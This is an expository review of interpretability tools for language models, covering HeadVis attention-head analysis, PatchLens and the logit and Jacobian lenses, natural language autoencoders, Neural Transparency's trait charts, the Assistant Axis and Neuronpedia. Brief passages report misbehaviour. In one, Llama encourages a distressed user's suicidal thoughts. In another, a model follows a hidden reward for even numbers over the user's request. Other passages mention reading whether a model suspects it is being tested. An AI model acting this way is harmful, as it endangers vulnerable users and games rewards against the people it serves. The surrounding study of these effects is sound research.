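HeadVis lists the feature pairs that contribute most to the attention score. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that a "Mary" feature at the second "Mary" interacts with a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue", and that features for the names of aunts and uncles also interact with each other. Suppose the "Mary" feature has an activation of 2, its partner has an activation of 3, and the pair's weight in the matrix is 0.5. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If the aunt-and-uncle pair adds 2 and the mixed pairs add nothing, the total is 5, and the list shows both contributions.

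OV attribution works similarly, pairing features at the attended token with features in the head's output. Neither method fully explains an attention weight, because softmax makes each weight depend on the scores of all the tokens. A score of 5 may produce a weight near 1 if every other token scores 0, but a small one if another token scores 10. The unexplained error can also hide part of the calculation.

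### Induction with inexact matches

An induction head continues a sequence that appeared earlier. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", the head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and makes "Sally" a more likely continuation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must make that token more probable. The mechanism described in the paper also needs a head in an earlier layer, which adds information about each token to the residual stream of the next one. The residual stream at "Sally" then includes the information that "Aunt" came before, which the induction head can match with the current "Aunt".

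Olsson and colleagues proposed that large models also perform a "fuzzy" version of induction that matches similar tokens. They had causal evidence for the role of induction heads in small models, but mainly correlational evidence in large ones. Luger and colleagues looked for induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their induction score measures a head's average attention where ordinary text repeats exactly. High-scoring heads in early layers often copied exact sequences, while those in middle layers matched more loosely.

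In a poem, one middle-layer head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. QK attribution paired a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. OV attribution paired a feature for a line break with one that predicts a line break. This head copies like an ordinary induction head, but it uses rhyme to determine where to attend. Other heads matched words with their translations or opposites, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

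The induction score counts only identical tokens, so it can be low for heads that specialize in looser matches. Users still have to read examples to find these heads. The explanation of the rhyme head is based on the attributions, but Kamath and colleagues had tested a related mechanism by intervention. In an "Aunt Sally" prompt, they removed the features for the names of aunts and uncles from the QK calculation of selected heads. The model then predicted typical names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

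### One head with three behaviors

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. One of the heads involved attends from a line break to the previous one, which helps the model compute line length. When Luger and colleagues opened this head in HeadVis, they found that it also attends from "776" to "1" when the model's tokenizer splits "1776" into those two parts, and that it links the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

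Different tokens can produce similar activations, so these might have been three examples of the same operation. As a quick check, HeadVis collects the token pairs for which the head's output is largest. Unlike a ranking by attention weight, this accounts for the value vectors. It then applies PCA separately to the queries, keys and outputs for those pairs. For the line-width head, all three plots had distinct clusters for years, split words and line breaks. Luger and colleagues had assigned the colors by simple rules about the tokens, so the coloring did not produce the clusters.

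Luger and colleagues use PCA to suggest hypotheses, not to test them. The directions it shows may have little effect on attention, and the plot may leave out directions that contain important differences. A stronger test would split the head into three heads, each with one behavior, and check that together they reproduce the original. Luger and colleagues have not done this, although they are fairly confident that the head has several unrelated functions.

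Unlike a neuron, a head could have several functions without superposition, because it can write different information to the residual stream in different directions. A neuron only adds multiples of a single direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart.

When Luger and colleagues tried each year from 1000 to 1999 in the same prompt, the head's attention was strong only from 1000 to 1986. The tokenizer splits all these years in the same way, and the attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that followed. Both gave reason to expect that the head would respond to the whole range. Luger and colleagues found the cutoff only by trying the inputs systematically, and they offer no explanation for it.

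### A head that does more than answer questions

Another head came from earlier work by Kamath and colleagues on multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose 1945 as the year the Second World War ended, a "correct answer" feature was active at that option. Selected heads attended to that option, which led the model to output "B". Suppressing the feature there and adding it to another option could change the model's answer.

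This seems to support calling one of these an answer-selection head, but none of its top-activating examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues also found a continuous cloud in the PCA plots rather than clusters, and it was hard to tell from the tokens what the examples had in common.

The attributions were more informative. In a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification task and a two-speaker dialogue, the head attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to use. The OV circuit always copied this content, but the features differed in each case, so it was still unclear whether this was one behavior or many.

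Luger and colleagues therefore took the "correct answer" feature and looked for others that became similar to it after multiplication by the head's key weights. The closest ones also indicated relevant content, but in a wider range of contexts. The features' directions were almost perpendicular in the residual stream, so the head's key weights were making them similar. For the line-width head's years behavior, the same analysis found only features about years.

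Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general function, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a few cases, and "relevant content" is vague enough to fit many other examples. A precise description would let them check whether the head behaves as predicted across the whole dataset.

### Attention to the odd one out

HeadVis also lists the tokens with the highest average attention. For one head in the middle layers, most of these were places, along with some people and teams. The head did not consistently connect related names, as this list might suggest. It attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. In sentences that Luger and colleagues wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe"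 to Zambia.

To test this pattern, they generated 185 sentences, each stating that five listed cities were in one country when only four were. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended most to the foreign city. If membership made no difference, this would happen in about 20% of them.

They also compared the head's queries for countries with its keys for cities, after subtracting the averages. The mean cosine similarity was −0.47 between a country and its own cities, and +0.01 between a country and foreign cities. In the residual stream, the similarity between countries and their own cities was +0.17, so the head's weights reverse the relationship. Because the vectors came from separate short prompts, the order of the cities in a list cannot explain this result.

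Luger and colleagues call the behavior same-set suppression. This explains what the head does on artificial sentences much better than what it does on real text, where some of its strongest examples don't involve places. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87.

Attribution showed that a Zambia feature at "a" was partly responsible. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With Lusaka, the Zambian capital, it fell to 0.10, and the median for 51 other African countries was 0.27. These results support the idea that the head suppresses attention within a set, but the gap between 0.27 and 0.87 suggests that something else about "Ivory" also matters.

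HeadVis can rank every head by its attention between a chosen pair of tokens. Luger and colleagues used this ranking to find an earlier head that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and wrote Zambia features into the residual stream at "a". The later head responded to those features and hardly at all to the word "a" itself.

### Starting from grammar or from ordinary text

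Dodrio would probably have missed most of these heads. Its syntactic score covers relations between words, and Clark and colleagues, whose method it follows, merge the parts of a split word before measuring attention, so the link between "interpret" and "ability" wouldn't count. A head that avoids related places also has no obvious position on a scale from syntax to sentiment. Dodrio is quicker for finding heads that track direct objects, though, because HeadVis has no score for grammatical relations.

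HeadVis still relies on human categories. Researchers chose in advance to measure induction and attention to the previous token, and HeadVis's attributions depend on the available features and their labels. Its advantage is that users can then check an idea against varied text. They may find that the original label was too narrow, as with answer selection, or that it covered only one of several behaviors.

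*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) argues that sorting heads into named types is too crude to show how they relate to one another, and that heads with several functions don't fit these types. The line-width head is a clear example of a head with several functions. Scatter plots are less restrictive than lists of types because a head can score highly on several measures at once.

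Researchers can now rank heads by such measures in many models. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (June 2026), Lin and Chanin announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads from 37 models on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models. As an example, they ranked the 192 heads in Qwen 3.5 0.8B by induction score and found one that helps the model repeat the name of a beetle, *Glenea anticepunctata*, by attending to the tokens that followed the same parts of the name earlier in the text. For Gemma 3 12B, Neuronpedia ranks heads by induction, attention to the previous token, attention to the current token, and entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention.

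Some parts of the case studies are harder to repeat than others. Anthropic's public code includes a finished interface, but users have to complete the programs that process a model's data and run live calculations. Attribution also requires a trained set of features. The release doesn't include the search for heads that connect a particular pair of tokens, which was used to solve the "Ivory" example.

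Anyone who ranks heads also assumes that the head is the right unit to study. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weight matrices of a small four-layer model into simple parts, trained so that only a few are necessary for any given input. In one layer, a head placed about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so it would top a ranking for that behavior. But several other heads in the layer also attended to recent tokens, and a single part of the query weights was largely responsible in all of them. Removing that part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it strongly, while removing other parts of the query weights made no noticeable difference.

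Luger and colleagues also suspect that some behaviors are spread across heads, although they knew of no confirmed example in a large language model. They were looking for a behavior that makes sense only when one views several heads together. The result from the small model may not qualify, because attention to the previous token is visible in each head separately. Still, a user who studied only the top-ranked head would miss part of the mechanism.

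## PatchLens and Neural Transparency: showing the residual stream to non-experts

To use HeadVis well, a person has to know what attention heads, queries and learned features are, and most chatbot users don't. Two recent interfaces are designed to show them part of what a model computes. PatchLens, from Northeastern University, translates the residual stream into words at every layer and lets users copy part of it from one sentence into another. Neural Transparency, from the MIT Media Lab, condenses the residual stream into a chart of personality traits for people designing a chatbot. Both teams also ran controlled studies, unlike the exBERT and Dodrio teams.

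### Transformer Explainer and the parts of a model

The PatchLens team compared its interface with Transformer Explainer (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a popular teaching website from Georgia Tech that runs the small version of GPT-2 in the user's browser. The site draws the tokens as bands that flow from left to right through the embedding, the attention heads and the feed-forward layer to a list of likely next tokens. Users can open each part to see the matrix multiplications, type their own text, and change the temperature, which controls how predictable the choice of the next token is. In one example, the token "visualize" has a probability of 73% at a low temperature and 22% at a higher one.

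Cho and colleagues gave 90 people who knew little about generative AI up to 45 minutes with the website, a blog post or a series of videos. The website's users then answered 73.3% of a seven-question quiz correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups. People who had watched the videos rated their own understanding about as highly as the website's users did, but scored lower. The website's users did less well on the feed-forward layer, the only topic without interactive elements of its own.

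The diagram shows which calculations take place but little of what they produce. Embeddings appear as colored strips, and nobody can tell from a strip whether the model has connected "Colosseum" with Rome.

### The logit lens

PatchLens replaces the strips with words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, use the logit lens, a technique that a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced in 2020. A language model normally multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix only after the last layer. The logit lens does so after any layer *l*:

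$$\text{logit lens}(h_l)=\operatorname{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(h_l)\bigr)$$

Here *h* is the residual stream at one token, *W*<sub>U</sub> is the unembedding matrix, and norm is a rescaling step that the model applies just before unembedding. The result at the last layer is the model's prediction, while the result at an earlier layer is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

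PatchLens arranges the results in a grid, with a row for each input token and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the highest-ranked token, with darker shading for higher probability. Clicking a cell lists its top ten tokens and dims the cells at later tokens or layers, which could not have influenced it. The models run on the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared research service, so users can study Llama 3.1 models with up to 405 billion parameters from an ordinary browser. The largest of these models has 126 layers, but only 8 to 12 columns fit on the screen, so users can hide some layers or show only every second or third one.

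Lincroft and colleagues mostly use the 70-billion-parameter Llama and the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". Llama splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, the last of which is "um". At layer 40, the ten highest-ranked tokens at "um" include "Rome", although the next word in the sentence is "is". The token that the final layer predicts after "um" is not among the ten. The cell therefore shows information the model has computed about the Colosseum, not just an early guess at the next word.

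### Dragging "Paris" into a sentence about Rome

A readable cell doesn't establish that the model uses what the cell contains. Activation patching tests this by copying an activation from one run of the model into another. It takes two prompts and three forward passes, meaning three complete runs through the layers:

1. The model processes a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and predicts "Paris". PatchLens keeps the activations.
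2. The model processes the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of", and predicts "Rome".
3. The model processes the target prompt again, but at one layer and one token PatchLens substitutes the activation from the source. The later layers then continue as usual.

In PatchLens, the user makes the substitution by dragging a cell from the source grid to the target grid. In the example, the user drags the layer 20 cell at "Tower", where the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third, onto the layer 20 cell at "um". The model then completes the Colosseum sentence with "Paris". A third grid shows the new run and colors the cells that changed.

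The final token, "of", never receives the patch directly. Attention heads after layer 20 have to move information to it from the position of "um", which now holds an activation from the Eiffel Tower sentence. Heads in earlier layers may already have moved some information about the Colosseum to the later tokens, but evidently not enough to keep "Rome" as the top prediction. If the user had patched one of the last layers instead, the answer would probably have remained "Rome", because the information about the Colosseum would already have reached "of".

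Lincroft and colleagues slightly overstate the evidence when they write that a successful patch shows the output depended on the information in the cell's tokens. Dragging a cell moves the whole activation, which consists of thousands of numbers, but the cell shows only the tokens closest to that activation. At layer 20, the activation might mainly identify the Eiffel Tower, with later layers supplying the city, and the patch would still produce "Paris". To test whether the output depended on "Paris" itself, one could change only the part of the activation that lies along the direction for that word.

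PatchLens also patches only one cell in one pair of prompts at a time. Researchers normally repeat the experiment over many layers, positions and prompts before drawing a general conclusion. Lincroft and colleagues turned down a request for patches at several locations because they wanted to keep the idea simple.

### What philosophy students needed

Before they designed PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, none of whom had done machine-learning research. The students used the logit lens through a programming notebook and investigated questions of their own. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One student wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in the middle layers and wrote a series of pairs such as "king: queen" and "actor: actress", ending in "pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but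 the last layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student wasn't sure how to draw a general conclusion about the model from this.

Ten of the 13 had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the usual way to display logit-lens results, and several asked for words instead. Many were surprised that the model predicts a next token at every position in the prompt, not only at the end. Several also wanted to change something inside the model, because the lens alone gave only hints about what was happening there. These observations led to the grid of words and the drag-and-drop patches.

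In a pilot with ten other philosophy students, the first version of PatchLens scored 51.9 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored out of 100, with 68 as the usual benchmark. Participants could not navigate the tool without help, so Lincroft and colleagues moved the instructions into the interface. Prompts that ended in a space could also produce misleading results, which made two participants lose confidence in the tool. PatchLens now removes these spaces.

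### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

For the main study, Lincroft and colleagues recruited people online who had no formal background in AI and at least a moderate interest in how language tools work. They assigned 32 of the 61 participants in the final sample to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer. Afterwards, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions about language models.

| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
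|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 (mean) | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding out of 5 (mean) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Mental demand out of 10 (median) | 7 | 8 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Different prompts of their own, including extended examples | 211 | 27 |
| Mentioned unfamiliar terms or missing background | 9% | 45% |
| Mentioned trouble operating the interface | 34% | 10% |

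The difference in correct answers was −1.22 (95% confidence interval −2.78 to 0.34), where negative values favor Transformer Explainer. The study could reliably detect only a difference of 2.20 or more. The result is compatible with no difference, a sizable advantage for Transformer Explainer, or at most a very small advantage for PatchLens.

The lower mental demand is statistically clearer, but it may be because people had less to learn with PatchLens, which has little to do with the interface. The PatchLens tutorial teaches almost no technical terms beyond "token" and "next-token prediction", while Transformer Explainer also covers embeddings, attention heads, weights and sampling.

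Transformer Explainer, like PatchLens, lets people type whatever they like, and many participants in the study by Cho and colleagues had singled out this option as helpful. In the new study, however, 26 of the 27 prompts from Transformer Explainer users only added words to the default sentence. PatchLens users instead asked for the capital of Australia, invented arithmetic patterns, and tested whether the model could know their favorite kind of pet without being told. They often borrowed the form of a question from the tutorial and supplied their own content.

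However, PatchLens did more to encourage experimentation than Transformer Explainer. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its guided activities include suggestions for writing one's own prompts. Transformer Explainer opens with a working example, and nine of its users never ran a prompt. The result is good evidence that a tutorial can get people to experiment, but weaker evidence that they do so because they can see inside the model.

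### Did the quiz miss what people learned?

Lincroft and colleagues take the inconclusive quiz result as evidence that such a quiz partly measures familiarity with its vocabulary. They argue that the quiz used the terms of a curriculum, so someone who had understood an idea in other words could still get the question wrong. They cite a question that asks what happens when a user includes three labeled film reviews in a prompt. Three of the four answers, including the correct one, refer to the model's weights, a term that Transformer Explainer uses and the PatchLens tutorial does not.

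Removing this question reduces the gap from 1.22 to 0.91, so it accounts for only about a quarter of the difference. The next largest gaps were on whether a model looks up its answers and why it can take in only a limited amount of text. Neither question relies on terms that only one group had met. The question about looking things up should even have favored PatchLens, whose tutorial teaches that the model draws only on its training and the prompt.

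Other adjustments change the size of the gap but not its direction. Transformer Explainer's users started with more interest in learning about AI, yet correcting for this and one other imbalance increased the gap slightly, to 1.28. Including six participants whom the researchers had excluded, mostly for manipulating the screening survey, reduced the gap to 0.54. Vocabulary may have contributed, but the evidence leans toward Transformer Explainer on the material the quiz covered.

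A better argument for PatchLens is that the quiz left out the main thing PatchLens teaches. To be fair to both groups, Lincroft and colleagues limited the questions to material that both tools could teach. No question covered what a middle layer contains, or what one may conclude from a patch that changes "Rome" to "Paris". In a fairer test of PatchLens, people would see a new pair of prompts, predict the effect of a patch, and then choose the conclusion that the result supports.

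Such a test would also show whether people draw overly strong conclusions. PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than Transformer Explainer users did but answered fewer questions correctly. With ratings and accuracy put on the same scale, PatchLens users' average self-rating exceeded their accuracy on six of the nine topics, compared with one topic for Transformer Explainer users. These comparisons are only descriptive, and a rating of 3 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular quiz score.

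### What the logit lens misses

The logit lens assumes that every layer stores a concept in a form the unembedding matrix can decode. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that only the last layers have to do this, while an earlier layer can use any direction that works for later layers. It also cites findings that the logit lens is biased toward some tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

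The logit lens can give a wrong answer when a middle layer represents information in different coordinates from the final layer. Suppose a tiny model's residual stream has two numbers, and its unembedding matrix scores "Paris" by the first and "Rome" by the second. If the stream is (0, 2) at some middle layer, the logit lens gives "Rome" a probability of 88%, ignoring the rescaling step. But if the remaining layers swap the two numbers, the final stream is (2, 0), and the model predicts "Paris" with the same 88% probability.

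Patching doesn't have this problem, because it copies the activation without translating it. But PatchLens users rely on the translation to decide which cell to drag, and a cell full of irrelevant words could still hold the information they want.

The tuned lens, an earlier remedy, trains a small translator for each layer to predict the model's final output. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, it tends to skip ahead to the final answer where a person would want to see an intermediate step. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change to an activation affects the final layer. A Jacobian is a table of such effects, with one entry for each pair of input and output numbers. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) defines the table for layer *l* by adding up the effects on the current and all later tokens,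 then averaging over many prompts and positions:

$$J_l=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'\ge t}\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

Here *L* is the last layer and *t* the position of the token. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives the readout as

$$\text{Jacobian lens}(h_l)=\operatorname{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(J_l h_l)\bigr)$$

The Jacobian lens differs from the logit lens only in the table *J*. In the tiny model, *J* swaps the two numbers, so the lens correctly gives "Paris". In a real model, *J* replaces all the later layers with their average effect. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains that the top tokens therefore indicate what an activation tends to make the model output across many contexts, which may differ from its effect in the current sentence.

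The Jacobian lens still describes everything in single tokens, and it works better at some depths than others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that its readouts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 were most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. Earlier readouts were noisy, and later ones mostly repeated the upcoming output. The "Tower" cell in the PatchLens example is only a quarter of the way through Llama's 80 layers, so it might be too early for a clear readout. *U-Space* (2026) mentions a newer variant, the R-Lens, that reads early layers more cleanly.

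Lincroft and colleagues considered these alternatives but kept the logit lens because it works immediately on any model the service offers, whereas tuned and Jacobian lenses have to be fitted to each model separately. They also wanted to avoid explaining a step that the model doesn't perform. The choice is reasonable for teaching, as long as users don't conclude from an unreadable early layer that nothing has happened there.

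### Sentences instead of single words

A list of tokens can't easily express an idea such as "the user may not be a native speaker of English". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to turn an activation into a written description and back. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives the activation and writes a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for a small error:

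$$\lVert h-\text{reconstructor}(\text{verbalizer}(h))\rVert^2$$

The method resembles a sparse autoencoder with text in place of feature activations. The error term doesn't require the text to make sense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first teach the verbalizer to summarize the passage that produced the activation. A penalty also helps keep the text readable. After training, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, where always guessing the average would explain none. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced that share only slightly, which suggests that the pair doesn't rely on a hidden code.

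In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ends in "had to grab it". At the line break, the description already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse and made matching edits, such as replacing carrots with cheese. They ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the results. About half the time, the second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", though some of the lines were odd.

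The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the edit might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but a line of code in the instructions rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using.

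The descriptions also contain false statements. One description for the rabbit couplet quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that isn't in the prompt. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Researchers can check a claim against the prompt only when it is about the text. For other claims, such as that the model suspects it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for support from other methods.

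Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, links to a public demonstration on Neuronpedia and notes that the method generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. Each autoencoder in the paper also reads only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, so a grid like that of PatchLens would need a separate autoencoder for every column. For now, the method is better suited to inspecting individual tokens in a conversation than to viewing all the layers at once.

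### Neural Transparency: a direction for each trait

People who build a personalized chatbot usually write a system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. A request to be supportive might produce a chatbot that agrees with everything. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) try to predict such effects from the activations that the system prompt produces in a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, before the user sends a message.

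Karny and colleagues chose eight traits: empathy, sociality, encouragement, humor, formality, sycophancy (flattering or excessive agreement), toxicity, and hallucination (making things up). For each trait, another language model wrote five pairs of opposite instructions and 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job. Llama responded to every situation under every instruction, giving 400 responses per trait. A third model checked whether each response showed the trait or its opposite as intended, and the researchers dropped those that didn't. They then averaged the activations over the tokens of each remaining response, and averaged those results separately for the trait and its opposite. The trait direction is the first average minus the second.

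To score a new system prompt, they take the activation **a** at its last token and project it onto the trait direction **b**:

$$s=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 3) for empathetic responses and (1, −1) for unempathetic ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. A system prompt with the activation (2, 1) scores (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2. To make the traits comparable, Karny and colleagues also scored prompts written to be as extreme as possible. They divide positive scores by the highest of these scores, and negative scores by the absolute value of the lowest. If the most empathetic of these prompts scored 5, the interface displays 0.4 for "empathetic" and 0 for "unempathetic".

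The result is a sunburst, a circular chart with two rings around an avatar the user picked. The inner ring has green, red and gray sectors for desirable, undesirable and neutral traits. The outer ring has a wedge for each of the 16 labels, and wedges with higher scores extend further, so the chart for a chatbot with a few extreme traits has a spiky outline. Hovering over a wedge opens a short definition and highlights the opposite trait.

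Karny and colleagues checked the scores on system prompts that a language model had written to express a trait at five different levels. The intended level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the score for empathy, sociality, formality, humor and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination. They had used the same prompts to choose layer 20 as the best layer, so these figures may be slightly too high. More importantly, the check compares the score with the intended level, and a chatbot doesn't always follow its prompt.

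### Eleven misjudged traits

Karny and colleagues asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support. Each participant wrote a system prompt and predicted how strongly it would bring out each trait. Then 42 of them saw the sunburst, while the other 38 saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone could talk to their chatbot for ten minutes and revise the prompt as often as they liked.

The predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 labels the researchers could analyze. (No prompt produced a positive score for "toxic".) People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, truthful, honest, funny and casual than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious. Karny and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably anticipate a chatbot's behavior from its system prompt.

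However, the study compared people's predictions with the activation scores, not with how the chatbots behaved in conversation. The count also understates how well people did, because their predictions correlated with the scores for all 15 labels. The correlation for empathy was 0.68, so people had a fair idea of which prompts were more empathetic. Their predictions differed from the scores mainly in level, and the two scales have no common unit. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting coarse ratings may have made the predictions look too extreme.

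The scoring method could also produce such a gap. Karny and colleagues noticed that shorter prompts received more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning. A participant who wrote a long, warm prompt might therefore get a modest empathy score and seem to have overestimated that trait.

The zero point is also a problem. In the numerical example, an activation halfway between the two averages is (2.5, 1), which scores 2.3. The interface would display a clearly empathetic chatbot, although the activation favors neither side. Subtracting the midpoint's score would correct this, but the published formula doesn't include this step. A similar offset could make nearly every chatbot look serious, for example, and "serious" was the label that people underestimated most.

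### Whether more trust is a good result

After the conversation, people who had seen the sunburst rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 in the other group, a barely statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.042). They also gave the chart average ratings of about 6 out of 7 for both helpfulness and wanting to use it again.

Participants with the chart produced designs that hardly differed from the other group's. They wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 without the chart, and their final chatbots scored similarly on every trait. They were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behavior. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy, since almost any sensible prompt produces an acceptable support chatbot, or that people needed more than one session to learn to use the chart.

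The evidence that trust rose is weak. Participants also rated their trust before anyone saw the sunburst, and the change from that rating to the final one did not differ significantly between the groups. The group that later saw the sunburst started out slightly more trusting. The final trust rating was also the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to reach significance, which could easily happen by chance.

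Even a solid increase in trust would be good only if the chatbots deserved it. Karny and colleagues argue that people gained trust by seeing how their prompts affected the model, and that this supports informed consent. But an attractive chart with random wedges might have the same effect. One participant asked for honesty in the prompt, saw from the sunburst that the prompt had not achieved it, and then received false information from the chatbot. That participant had good reason to trust the chatbot less, but judging the interface by average trust would count that as a failure.

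*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with *Neural Transparency*, is more cautious. It notes that earlier kinds of AI explanation could affect trust but often did little to reduce over-reliance or help people trust a system only as much as they should. One could test the sunburst by giving some people a chatbot with a hidden flaw and others a sound one. A useful chart would lower trust in the flawed chatbot and leave trust in the sound one unchanged, while a chart with random wedges would do neither.

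### One direction over a whole conversation

Neural Transparency reads a single token before the conversation begins, so its chart can't show how a chatbot changes during the conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead follow one direction through a conversation. They had three open models play 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and averaged the activations for each character. The direction, called the Assistant Axis, is the model's average activation in its normal assistant role minus the average over the characters it fully played.

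Lu and colleagues plot each turn's projection onto this axis, averaged over its tokens. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B talks to a simulated user in emotional distress. The line moves steadily away from the assistant end, and the model eventually encourages the user's suicidal thoughts. In other conversations, coding and how-to questions kept the models close to their usual character, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature tended to move them away from it.

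This display is less sensitive to the zero point, because a viewer looks for changes within one conversation. Lu and colleagues also tested the direction by intervening on it. Steering a model away from the assistant end made it more willing to take on another identity, and keeping the activations within the normal range reduced harmful responses without making the model less capable. A viewer can therefore use the chart to notice that something has changed. But the model could be playing a harmless poet or a dangerous companion when the value is low, and the viewer can only tell which by reading the conversation.

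## Neuronpedia: one page for every neuron and feature

Neural Transparency chose eight traits and then looked for a direction to match each one. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands or millions of directions first, and people then have to work out what each one responds to. They usually start from a feature page, a single screen that shows the passages that most activate one neuron or feature, how often it is active, the output tokens it promotes or suppresses, and an automated explanation.

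Neuronpedia, an open-source website by the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, hosts such pages for dozens of open models, alongside tools such as HeadVis. It lets users search over 50 million features and other vectors. In November 2026, Neuronpedia announced 8.6 million neurons from 9 models and 1.3 million community explanations on its blog, *The Residual Stream*. Even if each explanation described a different one of the new neurons, about 85% of them would have no explanation.

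### From neuron viewers to feature pages

NeuroX, a toolkit from 2019, ranked neurons by importance and colored each word of a text by how strongly a neuron activated on it. In May 2023 OpenAI published a web viewer for the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with explanations written by GPT-4. Lin created Neuronpedia that summer as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia used OpenAI's data and code, along with data from Neel Nanda's site Neuroscope. In an early experiment, visitors wrote their own explanations and language models scored them.

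Anthropic released browsers for sparse autoencoder features in 2023 and 2024. According to *Announcing Neuronpedia as a Platform to Accelerate Research*, Callum McDougall reproduced Anthropic's page design in a program called SAE Vis, which Neuronpedia then used for its feature pages.

### The page for a "notice" feature

Joseph Bloom trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia's page for feature 0 opens with three explanations by different models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's is "phrases indicating observation or realization". The explanations by GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both identify the word "notice" and its variations, and Claude's adds that these come mostly at the start of sentences or phrases.

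Two lists show the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most and the ten it suppresses most. To get them, one multiplies the feature's direction **d** by the unembedding matrix:

$$\text{effect on the scores}=W_U\,\mathbf{d}$$

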